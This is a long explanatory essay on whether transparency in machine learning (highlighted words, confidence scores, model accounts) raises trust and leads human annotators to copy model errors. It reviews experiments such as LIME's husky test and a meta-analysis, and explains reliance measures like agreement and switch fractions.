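# Does transparent machine learning increase trust, and when does it bias human annotators?

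## Labelling with a model's help: the question and its terms

Annotators label items such as reviews or images, often to train or test a machine-learning model. Some see a model's suggestion before they choose a label. Designers of these tools may also show the reasons for the suggestion or how confident the model is, arguing that people will trust a model more if they can see something of how it works. Researchers call this transparent machine learning. They have used ordinary annotation work to test whether it increases trust and whether the added information also leads people to copy the model's mistakes.

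In one such task, an annotator reads a short film review from IMDb and decides whether it is positive or negative. The reviewer's star rating determines the correct answer. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) includes an example from its annotation screen. The review begins "Just thinking about the movie, i laugh to myself", describes Anne Ramsey's character as nasty yet hilarious, and ends with a full recommendation. Most readers will see at once that it is positive, despite the negative word "nasty", but other reviews are harder to classify.

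In *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, Schmidt and Biessmann studied labelling with help from a model that was right on 80% of the reviews. They gave each participant 50 reviews, half of them positive, chosen so that the model mislabelled five positive and five negative ones. Nothing on the screen showed which ten were wrong. People working alone on similar reviews typically score between 75% and 80%, so neither the person nor the model is obviously more reliable.

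### What the screen could add

Without help, the annotator sees only the text. The simplest addition is the model's predicted label, "positive" or "negative". The screen could also show an explanation, meaning the reasons for that single output, such as a few highlighted words in the review or, with some models, a written justification. It could also show a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction, such as 93%. Finally, the annotator could get an account of the whole model: what it learned from, how it turns words into a label and how often it has been right. This account stays the same from one review to the next, whereas the label, explanation and score change each time. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a survey of research on how people work with automated systems, sort this kind of knowledge about the whole model under purpose, process and performance.

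Transparency covers all of these because it means any information about a model's output beyond the input itself. Since the term is so broad, a claim that "transparency" had some effect is incomplete unless the reader knows what was on the screen. Schmidt and Biessmann showed highlights without the label in 2019, and showed both together in a later experiment. If a designer adds both at once and annotators change their answers, nobody can tell which addition caused the change.

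A confidence score of 90% is informative if about nine in ten of the predictions with that score are right. Some models do not meet this standard, and an annotator who sees only the score cannot check whether the model does.

### From counted words to highlighted reasons

Both film-review experiments use a simple classifier that counts words. It is far more primitive than current language models, which makes it useful for illustration because one can follow every step. The program first discards word order and very common words such as "the" and "of". It gives each remaining word a value, which is higher if the word occurs often in this review and seldom in reviews generally. From 25,000 labelled reviews, the program has learned how strongly each word counts towards "positive" and towards "negative". It multiplies each word's value by these weights and adds up the results to get a total for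 each label. It then chooses the label with the larger total, and the gap between the totals determines its confidence score. No gap gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%.

Such a method will fail when a reviewer uses positive words to express a negative opinion. If a reviewer complains that a comedy was "neither funny nor charming", the method still counts "funny" and "charming". Sarcasm causes much the same problem.

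Schmidt and Biessmann point out that the words with the largest weights show the reasons for a prediction only if words occur independently of one another, which they rarely do in real text. If "Billy" and "Crystal" nearly always appear together, for example, the program could put all the weight on one name or divide it between them, and its predictions would hardly change. The weight of either name alone therefore doesn't reliably show how much the pair contributes.

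Two methods get around the problem. The first, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), makes thousands of copies of the review with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a small model to find the words whose absence changes the prediction most. Because the words are removed at random, they no longer consistently appear together, and one can read the small model's weights directly. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with almost any model. The second method uses a large set of reviews to measure how much each word's presence and the classifier's predictions vary together (their covariance). For the review on the screen, it multiplies each word's covariance by the word's value in that review and ranks the results. With either method, the screen highlights the top three words.

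The covariance method selects words associated with the label the model has predicted, whether or not that label is right. If the classifier labelled the Anne Ramsey review negative, the method would search the text for words typical of negative predictions and might well highlight "nasty". The annotator would see three yellow words, as on any other review, with no sign that "hilarious" counted towards a positive label. These highlights are evidence about the model, but whether they are also good evidence about the review depends on whether the model's label is right, which is what the annotator is trying to judge.

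### Trust and reliance

Trust and reliance are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Trust influences reliance through an intention to rely, but workload, lack of time or confidence in one's own ability can each keep a person's behaviour from matching their trust. Other writers define trust as a willingness to depend on someone, which Lee and See would count as an intention. The difference matters little for annotation work, because a questionnaire can hardly separate the attitude from the intention. Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a model's output, as reported in a questionnaire.

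An annotator reports trust by ticking "I would be happy to depend on these labels", and relies on the model by pressing "positive" because the model's label is "positive". Either can happen without the other. Someone paid per review may copy labels from a model she thinks little of to get through the batch, while another annotator may think highly of the model and still judge every review for herself. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore warn against treating a high trust rating as proof of sound behaviour.

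Reliance can be right or wrong depending on the model's output. With two possible labels there are four cases:

| | Annotator gives the model's label | Annotator gives the other label |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, as when the model labels a sarcastic, scathing review "positive" and the annotator agrees. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output, as when the model labels a grudging but favourable review "positive" and the annotator overrules it. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which in the batch of 50 would mean accepting 40 labels and rejecting ten.

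The table doesn't show why the annotator chose a label. A person and a word-counting program may both give a sarcastic sentence the same wrong label, even if the person never looked at the program's suggestion. To distinguish influence from coincidence, a researcher needs to know what the annotator thought before seeing the suggestion, or at least how similar annotators label without help.

Appropriate reliance in the full sense requires discrimination, which here means the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, not the unequal treatment of groups. A general opinion of the model cannot replace it. Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can really do. An annotator who thinks the film-review model is right about four times in five therefore has perfectly calibrated trust, but she still does not know which ten labels are wrong. If she would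 score 78% alone and cannot tell when the model errs, her best policy is to copy it every time, which gives her 80% and ten cases of overreliance. Raees and Papangelis would call this compliance rather than appropriate reliance, even though her score has gone up. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of whether a person is exercising any judgement.

### Two meanings of "algorithmic bias"

The phrase "algorithmic bias" usually refers to a fault in the model. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), for example, applies it to models that reinforce the disadvantage of some groups. A film-review classifier would be biased in this sense, or more plainly, unfair, if it misclassified reviews by non-native English speakers much more often than other reviews.

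Some researchers who study annotators also use "algorithmic bias" to describe an effect on the person. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) distinguish two meanings: ethnic or gender bias in predictions, and too much trust in a prediction, as when someone follows it blindly. We are concerned here with the second. Algorithmic bias in annotators is a shift of their labels towards the model's predictions, which is harmful where the predictions are wrong.

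The last clause is needed because the shift is not always bad. Suppose that six in ten annotators would correctly label a sarcastic review as negative without the model's help, but only four in ten would do so after seeing the model's mistaken "positive". On a different review, where the model is right, a shift of the same size would add two correct labels for every ten annotators. Schmidt and Biessmann speak of both beneficial and detrimental algorithmic bias, but they also explain the term as trusting an AI too much. The two uses are hard to reconcile, since nobody would normally describe a beneficial shift as too much trust. It is safer to read the term as "shift", because one can measure a shift without first deciding how much trust would have been proper.

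An unfair model and a biased annotator can occur together. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes a hiring algorithm that is biased against minorities and a person who is responsible for checking it. If that person defers to the algorithm, its bias carries over into the hiring decisions. But an annotator can just as easily copy the errors of a model that treats every group alike, and the film-review errors are of this kind.

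### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The worry about undue deference is older than transparent machine learning. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier studied it as "automation bias". They were mainly concerned with cockpits, but their scenarios also included nuclear power plants. Skitka explains in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, that industries introduced automated aids to reduce human error, but the aids may have made new kinds of error possible. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make commission errors when they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory information.

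The consequences can be serious. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. The term has since entered European law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be provided to users in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of this tendency.

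The relevant danger in labelling film reviews is the commission error, in which an annotator accepts the model's "positive" although the text plainly indicates the opposite. Every review needs a label, so she cannot overlook one because the model raised no alarm. Automation bias, the older term, means a tendency to defer to a machine. Algorithmic bias in annotators is closely related but, if read as a shift, means a change in their labels, which may have other causes. An annotator who reads a review carefully, weighs the highlighted words and finds them convincing is hardly deferring automatically, but her label has still moved towards the model's.

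Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, which Biessmann and Refiano describe as distrust of a machine-learning system even by people who know that its predictions are more accurate than a human's. Schmidt and Biessmann give the example of experienced doctors who ignore correct predictions, and Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. An averse annotator would repeatedly overrule the film-review model and lose many of its 40 right answers.

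*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* places aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of one spectrum. This is helpful up to a point, but it suggests that annotators who defer too much to a model simply need to defer less. An annotator can make both kinds of error in one sitting, for example by accepting five wrong labels and rejecting six right ones. If she became more sceptical of every label, she would accept fewer wrong ones but reject more right ones. She can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling right labels from wrong ones, so it matters a good deal whether highlights and confidence scores help her do that or merely make the model's answer more attractive.

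### The two claims

According to Biessmann and Refiano, advocates of transparency usually claim that explanations increase people's trust in a model's decisions, and also argue that transparency prevents both algorithm aversion and algorithmic bias. Schmidt and Biessmann, however, write that the right level of transparency can increase trust, while an inappropriate level can lead to algorithmic bias.

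This leaves two claims to examine: that transparency raises trust, and that the wrong kind or amount of transparency makes people copy a model's errors. Because trust is an attitude and copying errors is a behaviour, evidence for one claim does not settle the other. Both could be true of the same annotator looking at the same three yellow words.

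## The argument that explanations raise trust, and how it has fared in tests

The usual argument for explaining a model's outputs is that people will not use what they cannot understand, and that explanations help them understand the model, which leads them to trust it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) relied on this argument in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, the highlighting method described above.

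Ribeiro and colleagues start from the practical problem that people ignore models they don't trust. They distinguish trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. They argue that both kinds of trust depend on how well a person understands the model's behaviour. In their example, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor may know nothing about machine learning, but she can check these reasons against what she knows about flu and accept the prediction only if they are sound.

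Because explanations can also lead people to reject a model, the argument contains two claims. The first is that explanations raise trust, because people who see reasons will believe more of a model's predictions. The second is that explanations calibrate trust, so that people come to trust good models more and bad models less. Trust in a good model should rise under either claim, so telling them apart requires a bad model, which people should trust more if the first claim is right and less if the second is. Ribeiro and colleagues make both claims. They cite earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept film recommendations, but they also want explanations to expose models that don't deserve trust.

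Calibrating trust is more demanding than raising it. The explanation must be faithful to the model, and the person must understand it and know enough about the subject to recognise a bad reason. Raising trust may require none of this, since even a false explanation could do it if it were reassuring.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested calibration with a deliberately flawed model. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The model learned to classify by the snow, so on 60 further photographs it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

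The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the model's predictions but no explanations. The model was right about eight, but it had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and repeated the questions. With images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, so the students could see which patches had counted most towards each label. Three independent evaluators read the answers and judged whether each student had identified the snow or the background.

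| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the model** | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| **Mentioned snow or background** | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust fell, as it should have. This supports the claim that explanations calibrate trust and contradicts any general claim that they raise it. But the experiment was small and had no comparison group. Every student answered the same questions twice, and some may have grown suspicious simply because the researchers asked again. The experiment also did not include a good model, so it could not show whether explanations would have reduced trust in a sound classifier too. Finally, the fault was easy to recognise, because snow is obviously not part of a wolf. An annotator who sees "nasty" highlighted in a film review gets no such clue, since the word really is more common in negative reviews.

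Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did include a better model. They trained a classifier to sort messages from old online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the test messages, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 57.3%. The researchers then trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words. Its accuracy was lower on the discussion group messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%.

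The researchers then recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker compared explanations from the two classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers tried four ways of producing and selecting the explanations, with 100 workers for each. With all four, the workers were good at picking the better classifier, whereas choosing by accuracy on the old messages would have meant picking the worse one. This is better evidence of calibration than the husky experiment because the workers had to tell a good model from a bad one and couldn't succeed just by becoming more suspicious.

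However, both experiments concern trust in a whole model. An annotator needs to know whether to believe a particular prediction, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested this only with simulated users. They labelled a random quarter of the model's features untrustworthy and wrote a program that always identified and discounted those features. The program made good decisions with LIME's explanations, which suggests that LIME correctly identifies what a prediction depends on. This result doesn't show that a person would recognise a bad reason, because the researchers told the program in advance which features to discount.

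Someone can also trust a model without trusting a particular prediction. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, an image classifier mistakes an acoustic guitar for an electric one, with probabilities of 32% for "electric guitar" and 24% for "acoustic guitar". The explanation highlights the fretboard. They argue that this increases trust in the classifier even though its answer is wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That is a fair view of the classifier, but someone labeling the photograph should reject the answer, and a sensible reason for a wrong answer is unlikely to help them do so.

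### Lipton's objection

In the same year, Lipton objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers who promised trust had not made clear what they meant by it. ("Interpretability" is the usual term in computer science for whatever makes a model understandable to people.) If trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, accurate results can establish it, and an explanation adds nothing. If trust means feeling comfortable with a model, understanding the model may help, but that understanding need not serve any other purpose.

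Lipton considers two further meanings of trust that give explanations a larger role. One is confidence that a model will do what people really want, which it may fail to do even if it performs well in testing. For example, one might trust a model to forecast crime accurately, but not to allow for racial bias in its data or for the effects of sending more police to the neighbourhoods it identifies. The other is being comfortable about handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets right as well as how many. Handing over control makes the results no worse if the model makes mistakes only where people would too, but human supervision may always be worthwhile if it makes mistakes on cases that people find easy.

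The discussion-group classifier is a partial counterexample to the objection. It did reach 94% accuracy, but that figure was misleading, and explanations revealed the problem when test results did not. Lipton's argument is therefore strongest where test results reliably predict performance in use, which is close to the case for the film-review model. An annotator who already knows how often that model is right needs highlights only to help her find its wrong labels, and feeling more comfortable with the model does not help her do that.

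Lipton also warns that developers who design explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compares them with universities that cite "leadership" or "originality" to justify admissions decisions actually based on race or sex. He also says that in medicine, the short-term aim of winning doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term aim of improving health care, because a model that doctors find easier to follow may predict less well. These are warnings, not experimental findings, but they identify a weakness in the claim that explanations raise trust, because a misleading explanation could count as a success if success is measured by higher trust.

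### Ninety studies pooled

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 90 studies. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for work published between 2017 and 2024, found 1,305 records and excluded studies that did not report the statistics they needed. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (0.194 in the text of the paper), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 would mean a perfect one. The square of the correlation is 0.038, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their analysis. "Weak" is correct on the scale they use, where anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.

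The individual results also varied widely. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78.3%, meaning that nearly four-fifths of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the underlying correlations at 0.009. If those correlations follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. Explainability is therefore associated with noticeably higher trust in some settings and has almost no association with it in others.

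The pooled figure calls for caution. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation, so the figure reflects what people report much more than whether they accept a model's outputs. The correlation also doesn't establish that clarity produces trust, because someone who already likes a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy. Atf and Lewis concentrated on non-generative AI, so their result does not carry over to the fluent justifications that language models write. They did check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished and found little sign of it.

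The meta-analysis gives weak support to the claim that explanations raise trust. It cannot test whether explanations calibrate trust, because it counts a rise in trust the same way whether or not that trust was warranted. The graduate students who rightly lost faith in the husky model would count as evidence against explanations. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", presenting selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide. But their definition of trust includes both, so the pooled figure cannot separate them.

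### Doctors and other clinicians

Clinicians should be good at using explanations, because they have the kind of knowledge that Ribeiro and colleagues' imaginary doctor uses to check a diagnosis of flu. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed the experimental and interview evidence up to March 2023. Of 778 articles, only ten measured the effect of explanations on the trust of practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five of these. In two, they could raise or lower it, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. The other three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion. Rosenbacke judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in every study. One had only two participants, and another did not clearly report its number.

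The favourable results are less impressive in detail. In the largest study, Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians at three hospitals in Taiwan and found that those who considered the system's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. Because both measures are opinions held by the same person, the correlation does not show that explainability increased trust. Evans and colleagues surveyed pathologists and others in the field about software that highlighted areas of an image. About 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. These respondents were judging the change in their own trust, which is not the same as measuring trust with and without explanations.

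Gaube and colleagues had 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists examine X-rays with or without annotations that served as explanations. The annotations had little or no effect on trust. The non-radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with the annotations (p = 0.042, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a hundred), but the radiologists showed no clear benefit. An explanation can therefore help someone do a task without changing how much they trust the system, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect this benefit.

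The most important result for annotators comes from Naiseh and colleagues, who studied 41 medical practitioners deciding on chemotherapy prescriptions. They compared four kinds of explanation, including similar past cases and accounts of what would have changed the recommendation. The practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect ones.

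Earlier interviews by the same team suggest why. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped the explanations because they were uninterested, because reading them slowed their decisions, or because the explanations seemed redundant, complicated or irrelevant. Others misunderstood them, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. The argument for explanations assumes that people will gain understanding from them, but these participants often did not, even though they were experts with good reason to care about the answer.

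### Experiments on what people do

Questionnaires and interviews reveal little about whether people accept a model's advice at the right times. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this directly in a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The researchers pre-registered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose a convenient hypothesis afterwards. Participants used models that functioned identically but had either few or many input features, and were either "clear", with their workings visible, or black boxes.

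People who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, which is good evidence that a simple, visible model helps people understand it. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also less able to notice and correct for its sizable mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that they had too much information to process.

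These experiments are a serious problem for both claims about trust, if trust is supposed to affect what people do. Participants understood the simple, visible model better, but they did not rely on it more when it was right or catch more of its errors. The experiments were large and assigned participants at random, so the result is more reliable than most of the questionnaire evidence. However, these participants saw the workings of a whole model. Three highlighted words in a film review contain much less information, so they are less likely to overwhelm an annotator, although they might mislead one in other ways.

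*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations with another way to raise trust, letting people see how often the model is right. Its two pre-registered experiments had 1,511 participants. Each participant read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ages, shared interests and ratings of each other, and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. Participants could revise their estimates after seeing the prediction of a model that was right about 79% of the time. More accurate answers earned them a larger bonus.

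Some participants also saw a bar chart explaining the predictions. For one group, the chart showed which facts mattered most to the model in general, and for another, it showed which facts mattered to its prediction for that couple. In half of the experimental conditions, participants learned after each final estimate what the couple had actually decided.

Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

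weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's prediction)

Suppose someone estimates 40%, sees that the model predicts 80%, and changes her estimate to 60%. She has moved halfway to the model's prediction, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she stayed at 40% and 1 if she adopted the model's figure. Ahn and colleagues call this weight "behavioural trust", but in the terms used here it is reliance.

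Feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 of a standard deviation in both experiments, while the estimates for the two kinds of explanation were between about 0.09 and 0.15. Only one of these four explanation estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the effect of explanations did not hold up when the researchers varied a detail of how they calculated the measure. All four estimates were positive, so explanations may have had some effect on reliance, but it was probably small. The meta-analysis's correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 of a standard deviation between equal-sized groups with and without explanations. The studies differ in too many respects for a strict comparison, but explanations seem to influence what people report more than what they do.

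The explanations also did not make the participants' estimates detectably more accurate. Feedback improved accuracy in the first experiment but had no clear effect in the second, even though it had increased reliance in both. One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. Without it, participants went beyond the model's prediction in 8.5% of cases and moved away from it in 3.2%. With feedback, these figures rose to 21.3% and 6.6%. People who had followed the model and then found that their own first estimate was better often went against its advice on later couples. Feedback on this scale is rarely possible in annotation, because annotators usually work on items whose correct labels nobody yet knows.

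### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because not everyone wants an explanation to begin with. The marketing publication WARC describes a 2014 class in which different teaching assistants had marked the papers. The professor explained how he would use an algorithm to correct for differences between the markers, and students flooded him with complaints. René Kizilcec, a Stanford doctoral student in the class, later studied the same problem in an online course where students graded one another's work.

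In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec compared three levels of transparency about how an algorithm calculated students' grades. Students whose grades were lower than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also received an explanation. However, trust fell again among those given the most information. Transparency made no difference to trust among students who got roughly the grade they expected. Kizilcec concluded that designers should provide neither too little information nor too much, which fits Schmidt and Biessmann's later warning about an inappropriate level of transparency.

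The experiment helps explain why an average over many studies would be low. If explanations affect only people who have just had an unwelcome surprise, a study with few such people will find almost no effect. But the experiment had only 103 students, according to WARC, or about 34 for each level of transparency if divided equally, and not all of them were disappointed with their grades. The evidence that too much information does harm therefore comes from a small number of people. It also concerns only whether explanations raise trust. A student's disappointment might have been justified, because peers can grade badly, and an explanation that restored her trust in an unfair grade would have made her trust less well calibrated.

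In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) investigated expectations with a system much closer to film-review annotation. Their "E-meter" judged whether a piece of writing was emotionally positive or negative. Like the film-review classifier, it added up the contributions of individual words. It used 600 words, with weights learned from 6,249 short diary entries. On a scale from 0 to 100, its scores were off by about 16 points on average.

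In the main experiment, 41 people from Mechanical Turk each wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. All of them saw a meter move as they typed. For some, the system also coloured each word it recognised, green for positive and orange or red for negative. Afterwards they rated how positive their writing was, how positive the meter's reading was, and how accurate and trustworthy they found the system. The gap between the first two ratings indicated how far the system had violated their expectations.

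Among the 23 people who saw only the meter, those with a larger gap between its reading and what they expected rated the system as much less accurate (a correlation of −0.90). This is unsurprising, since they thought the meter had misjudged their writing. Among the 18 who saw coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the meter was far from what people expected, those who saw the colours rated it as more accurate than those who did not, but they rated it as less accurate when it was close.

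The participants' comments help explain both effects. Without the colours, people whose expectations the meter had violated could only guess what it was doing, and one thought it measured typing speed. The colours reassured some people that the system was at least meant to do the right thing. In an earlier study with 12 students, one had dismissed the meter as inaccurate and untrustworthy. This student began to make excuses for it after seeing from the colours that a sentence about a best friend's arrest had earned positive points for "best friend". But the colours also led people who were already satisfied to notice faults they would otherwise have missed. One had written "I was not thrilled" and found that the system treated "thrilled" as very positive. Another objected, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green."

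In *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), their shorter account of the experiment, Springer and Whittaker conclude that transparency may make a highly accurate system seem less accurate, because most of its users don't need reassurance and will notice only its small faults. It may also make an inaccurate system seem better, because many of its users are looking for a reason to excuse its errors. Transparency would then do the opposite of calibrating users' judgements. However, the experiment was small, and although participants also rated the system's trustworthiness, Springer and Whittaker analysed the effect of the colours only on perceived accuracy. The reversal is therefore only a hypothesis when applied to trust.

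The coloured words did reveal a real weakness, since a system that ignores "not" deserves some suspicion even when its overall rating is right. But this is again a judgement about the system as a whole. Someone who becomes more suspicious after seeing "thrilled" in green may reject a correct overall rating, and someone impressed by the highlighted fretboard may accept the wrong guitar label.

The content of the information also matters. Two restaurants in the same chain, less than a kilometre apart, used software that forecast their hourly revenue to help the managers plan staffing. Each manager could change the forecasts. The software worked as usual for three weeks, then showed additional information for the next three. One manager could inspect the data behind the forecasts (weather, past revenue and public holidays). The other could see local events that the forecasts did not account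 for. The designers meant these events to show where the forecasts were uncertain, although the screen contained no confidence score.

The manager who saw the data behind the forecasts came to trust the software more, raising the average rating he gave its technical competence from 3.8 to 5.6. The manager who saw the missing events, which showed the forecasts' uncertainty, came to trust it less and lowered his rating of its reliability from 3.8 to 3.0. Yet both managers became better at correcting the forecasts. Their corrections had increased the forecasting error by 4.2% and 0.7% respectively before the change, but reduced it by 4.4% and 1.7% afterwards.

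The trial had only one manager in each condition, so it can illustrate a possible effect but not establish a general one. It gives some support to both claims, since the reasons raised one manager's trust and the list of events made the other more aware of a real limitation. However, the managers' behaviour did not follow their ratings. The one who had come to think more highly of the software changed 63% of its forecasts, up from 35%, while the one who had come to think it less reliable kept changing about half.

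## Measuring trust and telling sound agreement from blind agreement

A researcher who had recorded only the restaurant managers' ratings would have misjudged how they used the software. Researchers who study reliance usually collect at least one of three kinds of evidence: questionnaire answers, how often people's labels match the model's, and how often people change an answer after seeing the model's.

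### Questionnaires

Only questionnaires ask people about trust itself. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) calls what questionnaires record "perceived trust" and contrasts it with "demonstrated trust", which people show by depending on a machine when they have something to lose. He cites experiments in which people's ratings did not match their actions.

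Higher trust ratings are desirable only if the trust is warranted, so Miller also wants researchers to deliberately vary the model's quality, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their two discussion-group classifiers. He recommends one design in which participants become familiar with a good model and a worse one, which the researcher can produce by adding random errors. For each new task, participants then choose which model to use without seeing its answer, and they earn a bonus for good results. If explanations calibrate trust, people who have seen them should choose the better model more often. Like a questionnaire, though, this design tests trust in a whole model, not in individual labels.

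### Agreement and the arithmetic of accuracy

The agreement fraction, the share of items on which an annotator gives the same label as the model, is easy to calculate. It doesn't measure trust by itself, because any two competent readers will agree about most film reviews. In the batch of 50 reviews, the model is right about 40. Suppose an annotator working alone labels 39 correctly: 31 of the 40 that the model gets right and eight of the ten that it gets wrong. Without seeing the model's labels, she agrees with it on 33 reviews, or 66%, made up of the 31 they both get right and the two they both get wrong.

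It helps to count agreement separately for the model's right and wrong labels. If there are only two labels, anyone who rejects a wrong one must give the right one, so

accuracy = a × P(follow | model right) + (1 − a) × (1 − P(follow | model wrong))

Here a is the model's accuracy, and the two probabilities are how often the annotator gives the same label as the model when the model is right and when it is wrong. "Follow" means only that the labels match. For the annotator working alone, the sum is 0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.78.

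When a is 0.8, following right labels one percentage point more often adds 0.8 of a point to accuracy, while following wrong labels one point more often subtracts only 0.2. Accuracy therefore falls only if following wrong labels rises more than four times as much as following right ones. Suppose the same annotator now sees the model's labels and gets 35 of the 40 items the model labeled correctly, but only five of the ten it labeled incorrectly. She follows right labels 10 points more often and wrong labels 30 points more often. Her accuracy rises from 78% to 80%, but she now shares five errors with the model instead of two.

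The limit is a ÷ (1 − a), so it rises with the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, the rate at which annotators follow its wrong labels could rise nine times as much as the rate at which they follow its correct ones before their accuracy suffered. The equation doesn't hold for tasks with more than two labels, because an annotator can then reject the model's wrong label and choose another wrong one.

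An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a combined score can mislead. Participants received AI advice either as a single recommendation or broken down by type of input, with or without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised the combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and by 3.8 points with the breakdown. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made people more inclined to accept advice, with no measurable difference in this effect between right and wrong advice. The higher score is therefore not evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

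### Switching after advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that even counting agreement with right and wrong labels separately cannot show whether the model influenced people's answers or they would have given the same answers anyway. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer both before and after showing them the model's, as Ahn and colleagues did with the speed-dating couples. This procedure comes from older research on how people use advice from other people.

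The simplest measure it allows is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements with the model in which a person changes to the model's answer. It leaves out answers that matched from the start, but as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, it describes how much people rely on a model, not whether they should.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore divide disagreements by whether the person or the model was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when their first answer was wrong and the model's is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the model's is wrong. The annotator in the example first disagreed with the model on 17 reviews. The model was right about nine of these, and she switched on four. She was right about the other eight and kept her answer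 on five.

The table compares her with two imaginary people who gave the same first answers. One then copies every label from the model, and the other always knows when the model is wrong.

| | Annotator in the example | Copies every label | Always knows when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| **Agreement fraction** | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| **Switch fraction** | 41% | 100% | 53% |
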